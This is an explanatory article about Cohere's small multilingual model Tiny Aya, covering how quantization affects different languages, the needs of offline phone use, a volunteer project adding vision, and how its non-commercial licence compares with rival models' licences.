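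A good model file can still perform badly with the wrong settings. Bakunga and colleagues found that Ollama, one of the easiest ways to install Tiny Aya, was wrapping users' messages in the format of Cohere's Command models, which lowered performance by more than 30%. The wrong format also made hidden end-of-message markers appear in the text and stopped answers from ending properly, according to Tiny Facade's *Tiny Aya Earth*, the page for the team's corrected file.

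### Whether compression hurts some languages more

Marie and Fujita tested compressed versions of five models on translation between English and 55 languages, scoring the results with COMET, a learned metric. The table shows how compression to 4-bit GGUF files changed the scores of two Qwen3 models when translating from English. Tiny Aya is between the two in size.

| Language | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B |
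|---|---|---|
| French | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Japanese | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Polish | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Bengali | −1.6 | −0.9 |
| Malayalam | −0.1 | −1.5 |
| Zulu | −1.3 | −1.4 |

The losses from quantization are small, but they tend to be larger in Bengali, Malayalam and Zulu. GGUF did better than the other three quantization methods in the study. At 2 bits, the 8-billion-parameter model lost about 2 points in French and Japanese and up to 17 points in Bengali and Malayalam. The language of the calibration text made almost no difference at 4 bits, but at 2 bits, calibrating on Bengali text improved results in Bengali.

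Three-bit compression seriously damages models of Tiny Aya's size. In *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, Thomas (2026) used the GPTQ method to compress two 3-billion-parameter models to 3 bits, with only English text for calibration. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The table shows the models' perplexity after compression divided by their perplexity before, so 1 would mean no change.

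| Language | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.35 | 1.39 |
| French | 1.64 | 1.71 |
| Hindi | 2.73 | 2.14 |
| Korean | 3.49 | 3.00 |
| Arabic | 4.37 | 3.65 |

On a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing would score 25%, the Qwen model's score fell from 64.7% to 41.8% in English and from 50.0% to 28.1% in Korean. All nine languages in the study have plenty of text online, so these results are stronger evidence of harm to languages with non-Latin scripts than to low-resource ones.

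Thomas also found a partial remedy, a correction of about 7 MB per language that developers can add to a compressed model. In languages with non-Latin scripts, it typically undid about 70% to 80% of the rise in perplexity. Averaged over the eight languages other than English, it recovered only 28% of the lost accuracy in Qwen and 17% in Llama. Developers can also compress the model again using more varied text. In *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026), a multilingual sample gave the lowest average perplexity across ten languages for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

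Compressing a model doesn't always make it worse at smaller languages. *Soro* (2026) reports that a Tajik chatbot lost very little accuracy when compressed to either 8 or 4 bits. But that model specializes in one language, so the result doesn't show how compression would affect Tajik in a model that also covered 70 other languages.

Compression can also cause damage that is hard to notice. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found that small models compressed below 4 bits could still use rare words fluently after losing the ability to define them. With a common 4-bit GGUF format, all but one of the tested models with at least a billion parameters kept that ability.

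Bakunga and colleagues tested Tiny Aya directly, running all four chat models in 53 languages. Surprisingly, 4-bit versions of Earth, Fire and Water produced correct commands 5 to 9 percentage points more often than 16-bit versions. Rounding the parameters is unlikely to make a model better in general. The two versions may have run with different software or message formats, or the rounding may have happened to help with this narrow task. In the same tests, the models did consistently well in languages written in Latin script, whatever the region.

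Another team in Cohere's mentoring programme, which included Thomas, studied compression of Tiny Aya itself. Cohere reports that the team found trade-offs between languages that a single average can hide, but gives no figures. The best choice for most phones is therefore a 4-bit file. Compressing the model to 2 or 3 bits to fit an older phone would probably do the most damage in languages like Khmer or Amharic, for which there are few good alternatives.

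### What else offline use needs

An offline model still requires a suitable phone and one large download. According to Miranda and colleagues, an entry-level smartphone can cost up to 48% of a month's income for the poorest fifth of people in the regions with the most languages. Of the 21 countries with more than 100 living languages, 12 are low-income or lower-middle-income. People in these countries can run a 4-bit Tiny Aya without paying for a server, but they still have to buy a phone with 6 GB of memory if they don't own one.

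Storage is also a problem if every app includes its own copy of the model. Bakunga and colleagues avoided this with a single Android service that several apps can share. Their three demonstration apps take up 2.6 GB in total, most of it the model.

Another team in the programme built an offline voice assistant for children, and a third built a tool that helps newcomers to a country understand official documents. Running the document tool offline is useful even with a good connection, because an immigration letter never has to leave the user's device.

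Miranda and colleagues surveyed 232 papers and found that only 36 describe systems that people put into use. Most of these systems came from partnerships. For example, a company's research lab worked with a charity and a university to build a chatbot for community health workers in Rajasthan. Governments rarely took part. Miranda and colleagues also advise developers to report energy and computing needs as well as parameter counts.

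### Adding vision to Tiny Aya

Many of the things people would like help with are on paper or in front of them, but Tiny Aya accepts only text. Volunteers in the mentoring programme are trying to add images. Cohere Labs Community's *Tiny Aya Vision* describes how their model works:

1. An existing image model with about 400 million parameters divides a picture into a grid and produces 729 lists of numbers, one for each patch.
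2. A small connector combines neighbouring patches, which reduces the 729 lists to 196.
3. The connector converts these into the form that Tiny Aya Global uses for tokens.
4. Tiny Aya processes them together with the user's question and writes an answer.

The team first trained only the connector, which has about 12 million parameters, on roughly 558,000 pictures with English captions. This takes much less computing than training a new model. The next stage adds about 280 million trainable parameters to Tiny Aya and uses a mixture of English and other languages. Finally, the team plans to merge the result with the original Tiny Aya to restore any text ability it lost. Merging worked well for Aya Vision at 8 billion parameters, but the team hasn't yet tested it at this size.

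An early version scored 45.5% on CVQA, a multiple-choice test about pictures from different cultures. Tiny Aya scored 25.6% without seeing the pictures, about the same as guessing. Cohere may be referring to this result when its summary of the programme mentions "nearly doubling performance in some experiments". The doubling is less impressive because the starting score was so low, but the model is clearly getting some information from the pictures.

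Scores were around 50% or higher in Portuguese and Spanish and lowest in Sinhala, Kinyarwanda and Oromo. The team attributes the low scores to the small amount of data in those three languages. None of the three is on Cohere's list of languages for Tiny Aya, so the text model may contribute to the low scores as much as the visual training does.

The project is unfinished. The team has published training code, but the code's public page, Cohere Labs Community's *Expedition Tiny Aya*, lists no releases. The team still plans to publish the model's parameters and measure its speed on devices.

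### Open-weight is not open-source

Tiny Aya is "open-weight", a term that refers to a model's parameters, also called weights, and not to the code that trained it. Cohere also doesn't let everyone use the weights for any purpose. OODA Loop was therefore wrong on both points when it wrote that Tiny Aya's "underlying code is publicly available for anyone to use and modify".

Anyone may use, study, change and share open-source software for any purpose, including business. For AI models, many people also expect developers to publish the training code and enough information about the data for others to build something similar. Tiny Aya isn't open source by this standard because its licence excludes commercial use and Cohere hasn't released its training data.

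Cohere Labs' overview of the Aya project, *Unlocking AI's potential, one language at a time*, can add to the confusion by describing the models and datasets as "openly licensed". That is true of Aya 101, which anyone can use commercially, but it overstates how open Tiny Aya's licence is.

To download the model from Hugging Face, users have to give their name, affiliation and country and tick a box promising "non-commercial use ONLY". Cohere Labs' page for the model refers anyone with commercial plans to the company's sales team.

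### What the licence allows

Cohere licenses Tiny Aya under CC-BY-NC 4.0, a standard Creative Commons licence, with an added acceptable-use policy. Cohere's text defines "NonCommercial" as "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation". This definition depends on the purpose of the use, not on whether the user is a company or a charity. Some cases are unclear, and the readings that follow are interpretations, not legal advice.

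A school that uses Tiny Aya in lessons almost certainly complies with the licence. A teacher may also copy the model file onto pupils' phones, as long as the required credits and notices are included. The licence doesn't require each pupil to fill in Cohere's form, which helps where few people can download 2 GB. A company that sells private tuition would probably need a commercial licence, even if its lessons were identical.

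A charity can use the model to translate leaflets for refugees free of charge. If it sold translations, it would be harder to argue that payment wasn't the main purpose, even if the profits went to a good cause. Cohere Labs' policy also forbids collecting or inferring sensitive personal information without a lawful basis and the necessary consents, which affects charities that work in health.

A start-up can't put Tiny Aya in an app that it sells. Offering the app free at first to attract customers probably wouldn't help. The start-up also can't easily run the model privately and sell only the results. In the Hugging Face thread *Question*, mrfakename asked whether this was possible with one of Cohere Labs' non-commercial models, and a member of the lab replied that the restriction covers both hosting and outputs. The licence text doesn't mention outputs, so a court might disagree. But the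 acceptable-use policy prohibits generating synthetic data for commercial purposes. The start-up could pay to use Tiny Aya through Cohere's servers, but its app would then need an internet connection.

A researcher may change the model and publish the result for non-commercial use if they credit Cohere, say that they changed the model and link to the licence. They can choose a licence for their own contribution, but not one that prevents others from complying with Cohere's. Labelling the whole modified model "Apache 2.0" would mislead people, because Cohere's non-commercial restriction still applies to the original part. Tiny Facade's corrected version of Earth keeps the original licence, and Tiny Aya Vision would have to respect it too.

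Anyone who breaks the terms loses their rights automatically but gets them back if they fix the problem within 30 days of discovering it. The permission is irrevocable for people who comply, so Cohere can stop distributing Tiny Aya but can't withdraw it from a school that already has it. The school also gets no warranty, so Cohere doesn't promise that the answers are accurate or that the model is suitable for children.

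### Licences of comparable models

Most of Tiny Aya's rivals allow commercial use.

| Model | Licence | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya | CC-BY-NC 4.0 with acceptable-use policy | Only by agreement with Cohere |
| Qwen3-4B | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| Ministral 3 3B | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| Gemma 3 4B | Google's own terms | Yes, except for prohibited uses |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Meta's own licence | Yes, but the largest companies need permission |
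| Aya 101 | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| North Mini Code | Apache 2.0 | Yes |

Cohere released North Mini Code, which it calls its first open-source coding model for AI agents, under Apache 2.0. This licence lets people use, change and sell a model as long as they keep certain notices. Businesses can therefore use North Mini Code for free, but not Tiny Aya, which is much smaller.

### Whether the restriction is justified

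Cohere makes its money by selling models and services to businesses, and some of them might stop paying if they could use its research models commercially for free. If a lab's only options were to allow free commercial use or not publish its models, it might often not publish, and schools and researchers would not get the models. The licence lets Cohere share Tiny Aya with most of the people it says it wants to help while charging companies that profit from it.

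The rules may also discourage careless use. Tiny Aya handles harmful requests less well in African languages than in English, so it makes some sense to require companies to talk to Cohere before they offer it to a million users. But a form and a checkbox won't stop someone who intends harm, and Cohere can't see what people do with a model that runs offline.

The strongest objection to the licence is that businesses often bring technology to the people Cohere has in mind. A small company in Kano that wants to sell a Hausa farming app can't use Tiny Aya without negotiating with Cohere in Toronto. It can use Qwen3-4B for free, but that model scored close to chance on the Hausa reading test. The restriction therefore does the most harm in the languages where Tiny Aya is most useful, and matters less in Vietnamese, where Qwen is the better model.

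Unclear rules are also hardest on small organizations. A large company can hire a lawyer to find out whether its use counts as commercial, while a village cooperative that charges a small fee for translation is more likely to give up or ignore the question.

North Mini Code weakens the commercial argument for the restriction, though Cohere may have different plans for the two products. Cohere could also protect most of its income without excluding small businesses. Under Meta's licence for Llama 3.2, for example, only companies with more than 700 million monthly users must seek permission. With a much lower limit, Cohere could let the company in Kano sell its app and still require a multinational to pay.
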